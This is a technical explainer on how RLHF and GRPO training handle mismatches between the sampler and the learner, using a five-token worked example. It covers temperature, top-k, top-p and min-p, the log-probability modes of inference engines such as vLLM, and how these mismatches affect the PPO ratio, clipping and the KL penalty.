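# Consistency between sampling and probability evaluation in RLHF: temperature, top-k and top-p filtering, dropout and the on-policy assumption

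## How RLHF samples a reply and then scores it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its replies. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, for goals that are hard to write as a formula but easy for a person to recognise. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its wider fame to the release of ChatGPT.

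*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, describes the usual three-step recipe. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good replies. Second, labelers ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward. Third, the fine-tuned model generated replies to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made the replies with a high reward more likely. In this third step the model learns from text it generated itself, and the training system runs the model over every reply at least twice.

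### Generation and evaluation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPT-2 model of Ziegler and colleagues chose from a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a prefix s (the prompt and whatever part of the reply already exists), the network computes one raw number z for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

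π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The generation program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, repeating until it draws an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes each token as an action, the prefix as the state and a complete reply as an episode.

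A vocabulary of five tokens is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that the prefix is "The weather today is" and that the model gives these values:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | −0.69 | 2.81 |
| cold | 0.25 | −1.39 | 2.12 |
| wet | 0.15 | −1.90 | 1.61 |
| odd | 0.07 | −2.66 | 0.85 |
| green | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.00 |

Adding the same number to all five logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these logits are only one possible set. The entropy, H = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out the distribution is. Here it is 1.27 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). It would be 1.61 nats if all five tokens were equally likely, and zero if one token had probability 1.

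Once a reply is complete, the training program feeds the prompt and the reply back through the network. This pass samples nothing, and because all the tokens are already there, a single run yields the logits at every position. Lambert gives the steps in code in *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF. The program shifts the logits by one place, because those at position t predict the token at position t + 1. It applies the softmax in logarithmic form, which avoids multiplying many tiny numbers, and then picks out the entry for the token in the reply. If the reply continued with "wet", that entry is −1.90.

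The system repeats this pass. Right after generation, it computes the log-probabilities and stores them with the tokens and rewards. It recomputes the log-probabilities at every later training step because the update needs their gradient and the weights have changed. The training program uses the same tokens throughout, regardless of how the generation program chose them.

### Why the expected score is zero

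To turn a reward into an update, the system needs to know whether the reward was better or worse than usual. The advantage A is that comparison: the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

g = average over the sampled tokens of A · ∇ log π(a | s)

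The factor ∇ log π(a | s), the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability, is called the score, a term from statistics unrelated to grading. Moving the weights along this gradient makes the token more likely. The update moves them in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

For a softmax the score has a simple form when one takes the gradient with respect to the logits. It equals 1 − π(a) at the sampled token and −π(v) at every other token v. Drawing "wet" with an advantage of 1 therefore pushes the logit of "wet" up by 0.85 and the other four down by 0.50, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.03, all multiplied by the step size. The increases and decreases cancel within one draw. They also cancel, for each logit separately, across draws, provided that the tokens come from the learner's own distribution:

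E[∇ log π(a)] = Σ_a π(a) · ∇π(a) / π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a)

Σ_a ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ_a π(a) = ∇ 1 = 0

For example, the token "green" is drawn 3% of the time, and its logit then receives a push of +0.97. The other 97% of the time, another token is drawn and the logit for "green" receives a push of −0.03. The average push is 0.03 × 0.97 − 0.97 × 0.03, which is zero.

Adding a constant c to every reward therefore changes the expected update by c times zero. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) call this baseline invariance in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* and credit it to Williams (1992). It lets a system subtract a baseline without changing the expected update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token drawn. The invariance holds only in expectation. In any one batch the constant still adds noise, which a well-chosen baseline reduces.

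RLHF relies on the expected update staying the same when a constant is added to every reward. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model with a loss that uses only the difference between the preferred reply's reward and the other reply's, so raising every reward by ten would leave the loss unchanged. The model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and they set it by hand so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero. If the expected update changed with the constant, the outcome of training would depend on that choice.

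In the derivation, π(a) appears twice. It is the frequency with which the generation program draws token a, and it is also the denominator, which the evaluation pass computes. The two cancel because they are equal. If the generation program draws tokens with different frequencies, the sum is generally no longer zero, and a constant reward then changes the policy.

### The PPO ratio and its clipping

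Generation is expensive, so one would like to take several training steps on the same batch of replies. With the plain policy gradient this is risky: Schulman and colleagues observed that it often led to destructively large updates. PPO adds a reference point. Before the first step on a batch it freezes the learner's log-probabilities, and the frozen distribution is the old policy, π_old. Each later step works with the ratio

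r = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximises the average over the sampled tokens of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip cuts off the ratio at the two limits. The usual ε of 0.2 gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

In the "wet" example, the token has an old probability of 0.15. If its advantage is 1, the objective grows as training raises the probability, until the probability reaches 0.18 and the ratio 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is smaller and constant, so the token contributes no further gradient. With an advantage of −1, the gradient stops once the probability falls below 0.12. The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If "wet" has a negative advantage but its probability has risen to 0.20, the unclipped term is smaller, so the token still contributes a gradient that lowers its probability.

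Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Using the ratio with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. These were small networks with continuous actions, very different from language models, but RLHF uses a similar range. Lambert gives 0.1 to 0.2 as typical for the clipping threshold ε, with two to six rounds of training on each batch.

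At the start of a batch, the learner and the old policy are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and the gradient of the PPO objective equals the policy gradient. A system that takes only one step per batch computes every gradient at this point, so clipping has no effect.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, trained on a limited range of text, and a policy that moves far from that range can earn high rewards for poor replies. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with. The penalty rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

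KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was after fine-tuning on demonstrations. In practice the system does not work out the sum over the whole vocabulary. It takes the log-ratio at the token that the reply contains and subtracts it from the reward at that position:

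reward at token t = (reward of the reply, if t is the last token) − β · ( log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. The log-ratio can be positive or negative at a single token, but its average over tokens drawn from π equals the KL divergence.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the code that OpenAI released with its 2019 paper, works through a three-token example. The reference model gives the tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. Before any update the policy gives the same values, so the penalty is zero. After one step the policy's values might be −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339, which differ from the reference values by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With a reward of 0.4 for the reply and β at 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's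 code for its style tasks, the last token receives 0.4 − 0.095, or about 0.305. The other two tokens are now less likely than under the reference model, so they receive small positive amounts of 0.050 and 0.006.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Most of the recent experiments on sampling and probability evaluation use a leaner algorithm and a different source of reward. In PPO the baseline comes from a value model, a further network that predicts the reward still to come at each token and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with a comparison among replies. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several replies to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiment, and gives every token of a reply the advantage

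A = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight replies earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, each token in the two successful replies gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in the others gets −0.58. The ratio and clipping are the same as in PPO. *DeepSeekMath* moves the KL term from the reward to the loss and estimates it at each token as x − log x − 1, where x = π_ref / π. This estimate is never negative.

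The other change is the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the reply, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Lambert treats RLVR as a separate stage of training added to RLHF, and *OR Else* (2026) names DeepSeek-R1 as the system that took group-relative training to a larger scale for reasoning. RLVR has no learned model of human preferences to over-exploit, and many research groups drop the KL penalty altogether. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so, as do Wang and colleagues, who draw eight replies per prompt and take one optimizer step per batch. Even with these changes, a GRPO system still draws tokens in one pass and computes their log-probabilities in a later one, and it relies on the same cancellation.

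### Sampler, old policy and learner

Three distributions over the next token are now in play, and in a working system they can be three different ones.

The sampler, μ, is the distribution that produced the tokens. It includes every adjustment the generation program makes between computing the logits and drawing a token, such as dividing the logits by a temperature or removing unlikely tokens by top-k or top-p filtering. Reinforcement learning textbooks also call it the behaviour policy. The learner, π, is the distribution whose log-probabilities the training program differentiates. The old policy, π_old, is the learner as it was before the current batch of updates, and it appears in the PPO formula only as the denominator of the ratio.

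Training is on-policy when the tokens come from the distribution that the update changes, that is, when μ = π. The policy gradient needs this equality for its expected score to be zero. PPO can do with slightly less. Schulman and colleagues collect their data by running the old policy, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition into the objective, as an average over tokens drawn from π_old. Under that condition the ratio does the job that *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) ascribes to it, which is to make replies from the old policy count as if the current one had written them:

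Σ_a π_old(a) · ( π(a) / π_old(a) ) · A(a) = Σ_a π(a) · A(a)

The correction applies to the choice of token at a given prefix, but the prefixes still come from the old policy, which is one reason to keep the new policy close to it. The leading factor on the left is actually μ(a), how often each token occurs in the batch, and it cancels against the denominator only if μ = π_old. PPO therefore lets the learner move away from the sampler during a batch, but it relies on the two being identical when the batch began.

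OpenAI's 2019 code satisfied this assumption by design. According to Hugging Face, it sampled from the full vocabulary without top-k or top-p filtering, divided the logits by the sampling temperature when computing log-probabilities, and turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps on each batch. At the first step, μ, π_old and π were the same distribution, and at the other three the ratio accounted for how much π had changed.

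## What temperature, top-k and top-p do to the token distribution

OpenAI's 2019 code drew every token from the same full distribution that it later used for scoring. Text generation outside training usually works differently. Developers run an inference engine, a program built to generate text quickly, which can alter the logits in about ten ways before it draws a token.

The main reason for lowering the temperature or filtering with top-k or top-p is the long tail of the vocabulary. Suppose that 50,000 unsuitable tokens have an average probability of one in a million each. Their combined probability is 5%, so a reply of 100 tokens would contain about five of them. Lowering the temperature makes such tokens rarer, and top-k or top-p filtering removes most or all of them. If a training system generates its samples with the same engine and settings, these adjustments become part of the sampler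 μ.

### Temperature

The temperature T is a positive number by which the engine divides every logit before the softmax:

μ(a | s) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

Because π(a | s) is proportional to exp(z_a), this amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

μ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/T) / Σ_v π(v | s)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared. The probabilities of the five tokens that could follow "The weather today is" were 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Their squares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.3408. Dividing by that sum gives 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003. "Fine" was twice as likely as "cold" and is now four times as likely. At T = 2 the engine in effect takes square roots, and "fine" is only 1.4 times as likely as "cold".

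As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Logits cannot be divided by zero, so vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, uses greedy decoding for any temperature below 0.00001, which means it picks the token with the highest logit.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation removes tokens altogether. The engine chooses a kept set S, sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity and applies the softmax to what is left. The result is

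μ(a | s) = π(a | s) / π(S) if a is in S, and 0 otherwise

where π(S) is the kept mass, the total probability of the kept tokens before the cut. The three common methods differ only in how they choose S, which Wang and colleagues define as follows:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the shortest list whose total probability reaches p.
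- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p_min of the highest probability.

With top-p at 0.85, the running totals in the example are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The third token takes the total past 0.85, so the kept set is "fine", "cold" and "wet", with a kept mass of 0.90. Dividing their probabilities by 0.90 gives 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. With min-p at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, and only "green" is below it.

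| | Learner | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k 2 | Top-p 0.85 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.348 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.515 |
| cold | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.246 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| wet | 0.150 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| odd | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |
| green | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept mass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
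| Entropy (nats) | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

The standard code in vLLM instead sorts the tokens from least to most probable, adds up their probabilities and removes every token at which the running total is still at or below 1 − p. In the example, this limit is 0.15. "Green" brings the total to 0.03 and "odd" brings it to 0.10, so the code removes both. It keeps "wet", which brings the total to 0.25. The code always keeps the most probable token, even if p is tiny. Its top-k step removes only logits strictly below the k-th highest, so a tie at the boundary can leave more than k tokens.

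The methods differ in how they handle peaked and flat distributions. If the five probabilities were 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004, top-k 2 would keep two tokens, whereas top-p 0.85 and min-p 0.1 would keep only one. If they were 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, top-p and min-p would keep all five, but top-k 2 would still keep two and discard 57% of the probability. Top-p never discards more than 1 − p of the probability, but top-k has no such limit and discards the most when the distribution is flattest.

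At a typical position, top-k and top-p filtering removes little probability mass. Wang and colleagues sampled mathematics solutions with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. In replies from their 9-billion-parameter model, the most probable token alone exceeded the top-p threshold at 60% of positions, so it was the only token that could be sampled there. For their 2-billion-parameter model, the filters kept 0.99 of the probability mass on average. At that average, an unfiltered sampler would draw about ten tokens in a 1,000-token reply that the filters would have excluded.

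### Rare tokens and impossible tokens

Temperature and truncation can have similar effects on entropy, but they differ in a way that matters for training, because every token remains possible at any positive temperature, while truncation can rule tokens out. The engine draws "green" about 300 times in 10,000 at T = 1 and 26 times at T = 0.5, but never under top-p 0.85.

The learner, scoring at temperature 1 without truncation, still assigns "green" a probability of 0.03 in both cases. The token occurs rarely in a batch sampled at T = 0.5, and a system can give those occurrences more weight, but a truncated batch contains none to reweight. The denominator μ(a) is positive at any positive temperature, but zero for a token that truncation has removed.

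Truncation multiplies the probability of every token it keeps by the same factor, so the relative odds of those tokens don't change. In the top-p example the factor is 1/0.90, or about 1.11, and "fine" remains exactly twice as likely as "cold". Temperature, by contrast, changes the relative odds of any two tokens whose probabilities differ.

### The order of operations

Engines often combine several adjustments, and the same settings can produce different samplers depending on the order. vLLM proceeds as follows:

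1. It removes tokens that are not on a list of allowed tokens, if the user has supplied one, and then any banned words.
2. It enforces a minimum length and adds any fixed bonuses or deductions that the user has set for particular tokens.
3. It applies the penalties for repetition.
4. It divides the logits by the temperature.
5. It applies min-p.
6. It applies top-k, then top-p, and draws the token.

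The steps applied before temperature can change which token has the highest logit, so they also affect greedy decoding. Temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p never change which token is most probable, so they matter only when the engine samples randomly.

Temperature comes before truncation, so it affects which tokens are kept as well as their probabilities. At T = 0.5, "fine" and "cold" have a combined probability of 0.917, so top-p 0.85 keeps only those two, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20. An engine that applied top-p first would keep three tokens and, after applying temperature, draw them with probabilities 0.746, 0.187 and 0.067. At T = 2, the same top-p setting keeps four tokens, because the distribution is flatter and more tokens are needed to reach 0.85.

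Temperature changes which tokens min-p keeps. After the temperature step, a token survives if (π(a)/π_max)^(1/T) ≥ p_min, where π_max is the highest probability, or equivalently if π(a)/π_max ≥ p_min^T. With p_min at 0.1, a token needs at least 10% of the top token's original probability at T = 1, about 32% at T = 0.5 and only 1% at T = 2. In the example, min-p keeps four, two and five tokens respectively. Only top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature never changes their ranking.

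The order of top-k and top-p also matters. vLLM applies top-k first, rescales the remaining probabilities, and then applies top-p. With top-k 3 and top-p 0.8, the rescaled probabilities are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. The first two add up to 0.833, so the final set is "fine" and "cold". With the original probabilities, those two add up to only 0.75, so top-p would also keep "wet". FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines for inference, applies top-k first by default and has a "joint" setting that applies both filters at once. A training program that reconstructs the kept set from its own logits has to follow the engine's order, or it will sometimes get a different set.

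### Sharper and flatter samplers

The samplers in the table seem to fall into two groups, those that favour the tokens the model already prefers and those that favour the rest. Wang and colleagues define these groups using the ratio μ(a)/π(a), the factor by which the sampler raises or lowers a token's probability. A sampler is sharper than the learner if a more probable token never has a smaller ratio than a less probable one, and flatter if it never has a larger ratio. A sampler identical to the learner has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so it meets both conditions.

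| μ/π | T = 0.5 | Top-p 0.85 | T = 2 | T = 2, then top-k 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 1.47 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| cold | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| wet | 0.44 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.62 |
| odd | 0.21 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 |
| green | 0.09 | 0 | 2.84 | 0 |

With temperature T, the ratio of the sampler's probability to the learner's is proportional to π(a)^(1/T − 1), where π(a) is the learner's probability for token a. When T is below 1, the exponent is positive, so the ratio rises with π(a) and the sampler's distribution is sharper than the learner's. When T is above 1, the exponent is negative and the sampler's distribution is flatter. Mixing the learner's distribution with a uniform one also gives a flatter sampler.

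Top-k, top-p and min-p all sharpen the distribution. Each keeps a set S of the most probable tokens, for which the ratio is 1/π(S), and gives all other tokens a ratio of zero. Applying the filters in sequence still keeps only the most probable tokens, because rescaling does not change the ranking. A temperature of at most 1 followed by truncation also sharpens the distribution, since both steps favour the more probable tokens.

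A sampler that applies a temperature above 1 and then truncates is neither sharper nor flatter than the learner under these definitions. In the last column of the table, the ratio climbs from 0.89 for "fine" to 1.62 for "wet", which rules out a sharper sampler, and then drops to zero, which rules out a flatter one. The result can be more or less spread out than the learner, whose entropy is 1.27 nats. At T = 2, top-k 3 gives 1.07 nats, while top-p 0.85 keeps a fourth token and gives 1.33.

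The definition concerns the order of the ratios, not the entropy itself. Wang and colleagues prove that this order determines whether sampler mismatch raises or lowers the learner's entropy during training. For a hot sampler with truncation, the direction depends on the learner's distribution.

### Penalties, minimum lengths and banned tokens

Presence and frequency penalties also make μ differ from π. A presence penalty subtracts a constant from the logit of every token already in the reply, and a frequency penalty subtracts a constant for each earlier occurrence. If "wet" has already occurred, a presence penalty of 1 lowers its logit from 1.61 to 0.61 and its probability from 0.15 to 0.061, which puts it behind "odd" at 0.077. The penalty depends on which tokens the reply already contains rather than on how the tokens rank, so it doesn't simply sharpen or flatten the distribution. The engine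 subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, so a penalty of 1 at T = 0.5 lowers the scaled logit by 2.

To apply a repetition penalty, the engine usually divides a positive logit by a constant such as 1.2 and multiplies a negative one by it. The result therefore depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logits. If all five logits in the example were 1.61 lower, the logit of "wet" would be zero and the penalty would not change it.

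A minimum length blocks the end marker until the reply is long enough. SGLang, another open-source engine, does this by setting the end marker's logit to minus infinity. Banned words and lists of allowed tokens work in the same way. These are all truncations because they make some tokens impossible, but the tokens they remove need not be the least probable ones. Banning "fine" doubles the probability of each of the other four tokens and makes the sampler flatter, while banning "cold" makes it neither flatter nor sharper. A minimum length can also flatten the sampler when the end marker is the most probable token.

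### Raw and processed log-probabilities

An engine can return a log-probability with each token. By default, vLLM computes this value from the model's original logits, before any adjustment, so it does not describe the distribution from which vLLM drew the token. The logprobs-mode setting lets users choose raw or processed values, each as logits or log-probabilities. Processed values reflect all the adjustments, including banned words, temperature, top-k and top-p.

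If the engine draws "cold", the values compare as follows:

| Setting | Raw | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| T = 0.5 | −1.39 | −1.70 |
| Top-p 0.85 | −1.39 | −1.28 |
| T = 0.5, then top-p 0.85 | −1.39 | −1.61 |

The raw value is the learner's log-probability at temperature 1, as the engine computes it. It is an error only when a training program uses it as log μ. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) needed μ to calculate importance weights, the factors π/μ that correct for sampling tokens from μ instead of π. Pan sampled at T = 0.8 with the learner at temperature 1 and switched vLLM to processed log-probabilities, noting that the default would make the weights wrong without warning. With T = 0.5, the correct weight for "cold" is 0.25/0.183, or 1.36. If the engine and the training program otherwise agree, the raw value gives a weight of 1,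 which corrects nothing.

vLLM's previous engine, V0, returned log-probabilities computed after penalties and temperature, according to a comment in the vLLM source code. The developers have since retired V0, so a training program written for it can run unchanged on the current version but receive log-probabilities computed differently.

Returning processed values also slows sampling somewhat. On Nvidia GPUs, vLLM can use FlashInfer for top-k and top-p sampling, which avoids sorting the vocabulary by drawing candidates and rejecting those outside the kept set. FlashInfer does not expose the truncated distribution, so in processed mode vLLM falls back on its standard code, which sorts all the logits whenever top-p is on. Under greedy decoding, processed values do not describe the sampler. The engine picks "fine" with certainty, so the log-probability should be zero, but vLLM skips the temperature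 step and returns −0.69.

SGLang's documentation describes `return_logprob` only as "Whether to return log probabilities for tokens", without specifying whether they are raw or processed. A user can check by requesting the log-probability of the same token after the same prompt at two temperatures. Only a processed value will change by more than rounding error.

### Settings inherited from the model

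An engine may truncate the token distribution even if nobody on the training side asked for it. Many published models include a file called generation_config.json with the developer's recommended settings for ordinary use. According to SGLang's *Sampling parameters*, the engine takes several of its defaults from this file unless the operator starts the server with "--sampling-defaults openai". Modular documents similar behavior for its own inference engine, which uses values in the request first, then those in the model's file, then its own defaults.

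When a request leaves out a setting, the server may fill in a default that still changes the distribution. Wang and colleagues found an example in the reinforcement learning code of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training library. The program that requests replies does not set top-k, so the server takes the value from the model's file, which for Qwen3 is 20. They inferred this from the source code without running it. To sample from the full distribution on such a server, the request has to set temperature and top-p to 1 and turn off top-k, min-p and all penalties.

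## What the PPO ratio and the KL penalty measure when the adjustments are left out

A system that samples at T = 0.5 or with top-p 0.85 must decide which probabilities go into the PPO ratio π / π_old. There are three common arrangements:

- Pipeline A takes the old log-probability from the adjusted sampler and computes the new one from the learner's unadjusted logits.
- Pipeline B computes both from unadjusted logits.
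- Pipeline C applies the sampling adjustments to both.

Under exact sampling, with temperature 1 and no truncation, the three are identical. A system can also correct for temperature but not for truncation. Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 training programs and found that 13 divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature, as in pipeline C. Five of the 13, including OpenRLHF and AReaL, do not correct for truncation. These five sample from the full distribution by default, so the mismatch appears only when a user turns on top-k or top-p.

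### Pipeline A: outside the clip range before any update

Suppose the engine samples the five-token example at T = 0.5 and reports processed log-probabilities, and the training program scores the same tokens at temperature 1. Before the weights have changed at all, the ratio is π/μ:

| Token | Learner π | Sampler μ | Ratio π/μ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.68 | raises it | no gradient |
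| cold | 0.250 | 0.183 | 1.36 | no gradient | lowers it |
| wet | 0.150 | 0.066 | 2.27 | no gradient | lowers it |
| odd | 0.070 | 0.014 | 4.87 | no gradient | lowers it |
| green | 0.030 | 0.003 | 11.4 | no gradient | lowers it |

All five ratios lie outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1.2, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 0.8. A good reply therefore cannot reinforce "cold", "wet", "odd" or "green", and a bad reply cannot lower the probability of "fine". The unclipped gradient is proportional to the ratio, so when a bad reply contains "green", the gradient lowering that token's probability is about 11 times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1.

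Clipping therefore sharpens the learner even if the rewards contain no information. If every draw has an advantage of +1, only "fine" contributes, and its logit rises by an average of 0.25 times the step size while the other four fall. If every draw has an advantage of −1, only the other four tokens contribute, but the expected update is the same. This is because the scores of all five tokens, weighted by π, add up to zero, so subtracting the weighted scores of four is the same as adding that of the fifth. Random rewards, half +1 and half −1, therefore push "fine" up just as fast. Centering the rewards on zero does not prevent this, because both signs push in the same direction.

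This problem disappears without clipping. When sampling differs only in temperature, π/μ is the correct importance weight, so a constant advantage has no expected effect. The error arises because PPO's clip range is designed for a ratio that starts at 1.

At T = 2 the pattern reverses. The ratios are 1.44, 1.02, 0.79, 0.54 and 0.35, so positive advantages reinforce every token except "fine", and negative advantages lower the probabilities of only "fine" and "cold". Temperatures closer to 1 mainly affect rare tokens. At T = 0.9 the ratios run from 0.94 to 1.29, and only "green" is out of range. But a real vocabulary has thousands of tokens rarer than "green", and with the same normalising constant, every token with a probability below about 0.056 would start with a ratio above 1.2.

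Under truncation, every kept token starts with the same ratio, equal to the total probability of the kept tokens before renormalization. With top-p 0.85 the ratio starts at 0.90, which is inside the clipping range but below 1, so a token's probability can rise by a third before clipping takes effect but fall by only 11%. With top-k 2 the ratio starts at 0.75, below the clipping range, so negative advantages produce no gradient at this position in the first update.

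A temperature mismatch changes the spread of the ratios but not their average, because the average of π/μ over tokens drawn from μ is Σ_a π(a) = 1. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) compute an effective sample size from the ratios, which is the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares. It equals 1 when all ratios are the same. In the example, it is 0.59 at T = 0.5, so 100 sampled tokens are worth roughly 59 on-policy ones.

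### Pipeline B: a ratio of 1 on off-policy data

In pipeline B, the training program runs the learner over the finished replies, stores the unadjusted log-probabilities as π_old, and starts updating. At the first update the learner's weights have not changed, so every ratio is exactly 1, whatever temperature or truncation the engine used. No token is clipped, and the normalized effective sample size is 1. A test that checks whether the ratio equals 1 before the first update will therefore pass.

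The test passes because the ratio does not include μ. In this pipeline the ratio measures how far the learner has moved since the batch began, regardless of how the tokens were sampled. A system meant to run pipeline A can also end up running this one if it uses vLLM's default raw log-probabilities as the old ones.

The mismatch still affects the gradient. At one prefix, with A the advantage, the expected update at a ratio of 1 is the average of A · ∇ log π(a) over tokens drawn from μ. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

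E_μ[A · ∇ log π] = E_μ[A] · E_μ[∇ log π] + Cov_μ(A, ∇ log π)

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls the first term the drift and the second term, the covariance, the signal. Only the signal depends on which token led to which reward. The drift depends on the average advantage at the prefix and on the expected score, which is zero on-policy and generally nonzero otherwise.

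Suppose that under top-p 0.85 the reward is 1 if the engine draws "cold" and 0 otherwise, with no baseline. The sampler draws "cold" with probability 0.278, so that is the average advantage. The expected changes to the logits, per unit of step size, are:

| Token | Drift | Covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | +0.015 | −0.154 | −0.139 |
| cold | +0.008 | +0.201 | +0.208 |
| wet | +0.005 | −0.046 | −0.042 |
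| odd | −0.019 | 0 | −0.019 |
| green | −0.008 | 0 | −0.008 |

The update correctly favours "cold". It also lowers the probabilities of "odd" and "green", but that change is all drift, because the engine could not draw either token, so the batch contains no evidence about them.

### A constant advantage as a pull toward the sampler

If every token earns the same advantage c, the covariance is zero and only drift remains. Its direction follows from the KL divergence between sampler and learner:

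KL(μ ‖ π) = Σ_a μ(a) log μ(a) − Σ_a μ(a) log π(a)

Hold μ fixed, since the engine has already drawn the tokens. Then only the last sum depends on the learner's weights, and

∇ KL(μ ‖ π) = −Σ_a μ(a) ∇ log π(a) = −E_μ[∇ log π]

The expected update from a constant advantage is therefore

c · E_μ[∇ log π] = −c · ∇ KL(μ ‖ π)

A positive constant c moves the learner's distribution π toward the sampler's distribution μ, and a negative one moves it away. Averaged over μ, the changes to the logits are proportional to c · (μ − π). With top-p 0.85 and c = 1, these values are 0.056, 0.028, 0.017, −0.07 and −0.03.

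Under top-p 0.85 the engine never draws "green", so that token's logit receives −0.03 every time and never gets the rare, large positive value that offsets this under exact sampling.

At T = 0.5, the three pipelines compare as follows when every token earns the same advantage, with clipping at 0.2:

| Token | A, advantage +1 | A, advantage −1 | B, advantage +1 | B, advantage −1 | C, either sign |
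|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | +0.250 | +0.250 | +0.234 | −0.234 | 0 |
| cold | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.067 | +0.067 | 0 |
| wet | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.084 | +0.084 | 0 |
| odd | −0.035 | −0.035 | −0.056 | +0.056 | 0 |
| green | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.027 | +0.027 | 0 |

Pipeline C gives zero because the learner's adjusted distribution is the one the samples came from, which makes the data on-policy again. But training now optimises the adjusted distribution, so results can differ if the finished model runs with other settings. OpenAI's 2019 code handled temperature this way. When Hugging Face left out the division by temperature in an informal test, for which it published no figures, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

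Pulling the learner toward the sampler amounts to ordinary supervised training on the sampler's output. If the sampler were a fixed model, the pull would end once the learner matched it. In reinforcement learning, however, the engine receives the learner's new weights and applies its adjustments again. At T = 0.5, a learner that matched the sampler would give "fine" a probability of 0.734, and the next sampler would draw it with probability 0.934. Marek and Ryabinin identify this moving target as the source of the instability.

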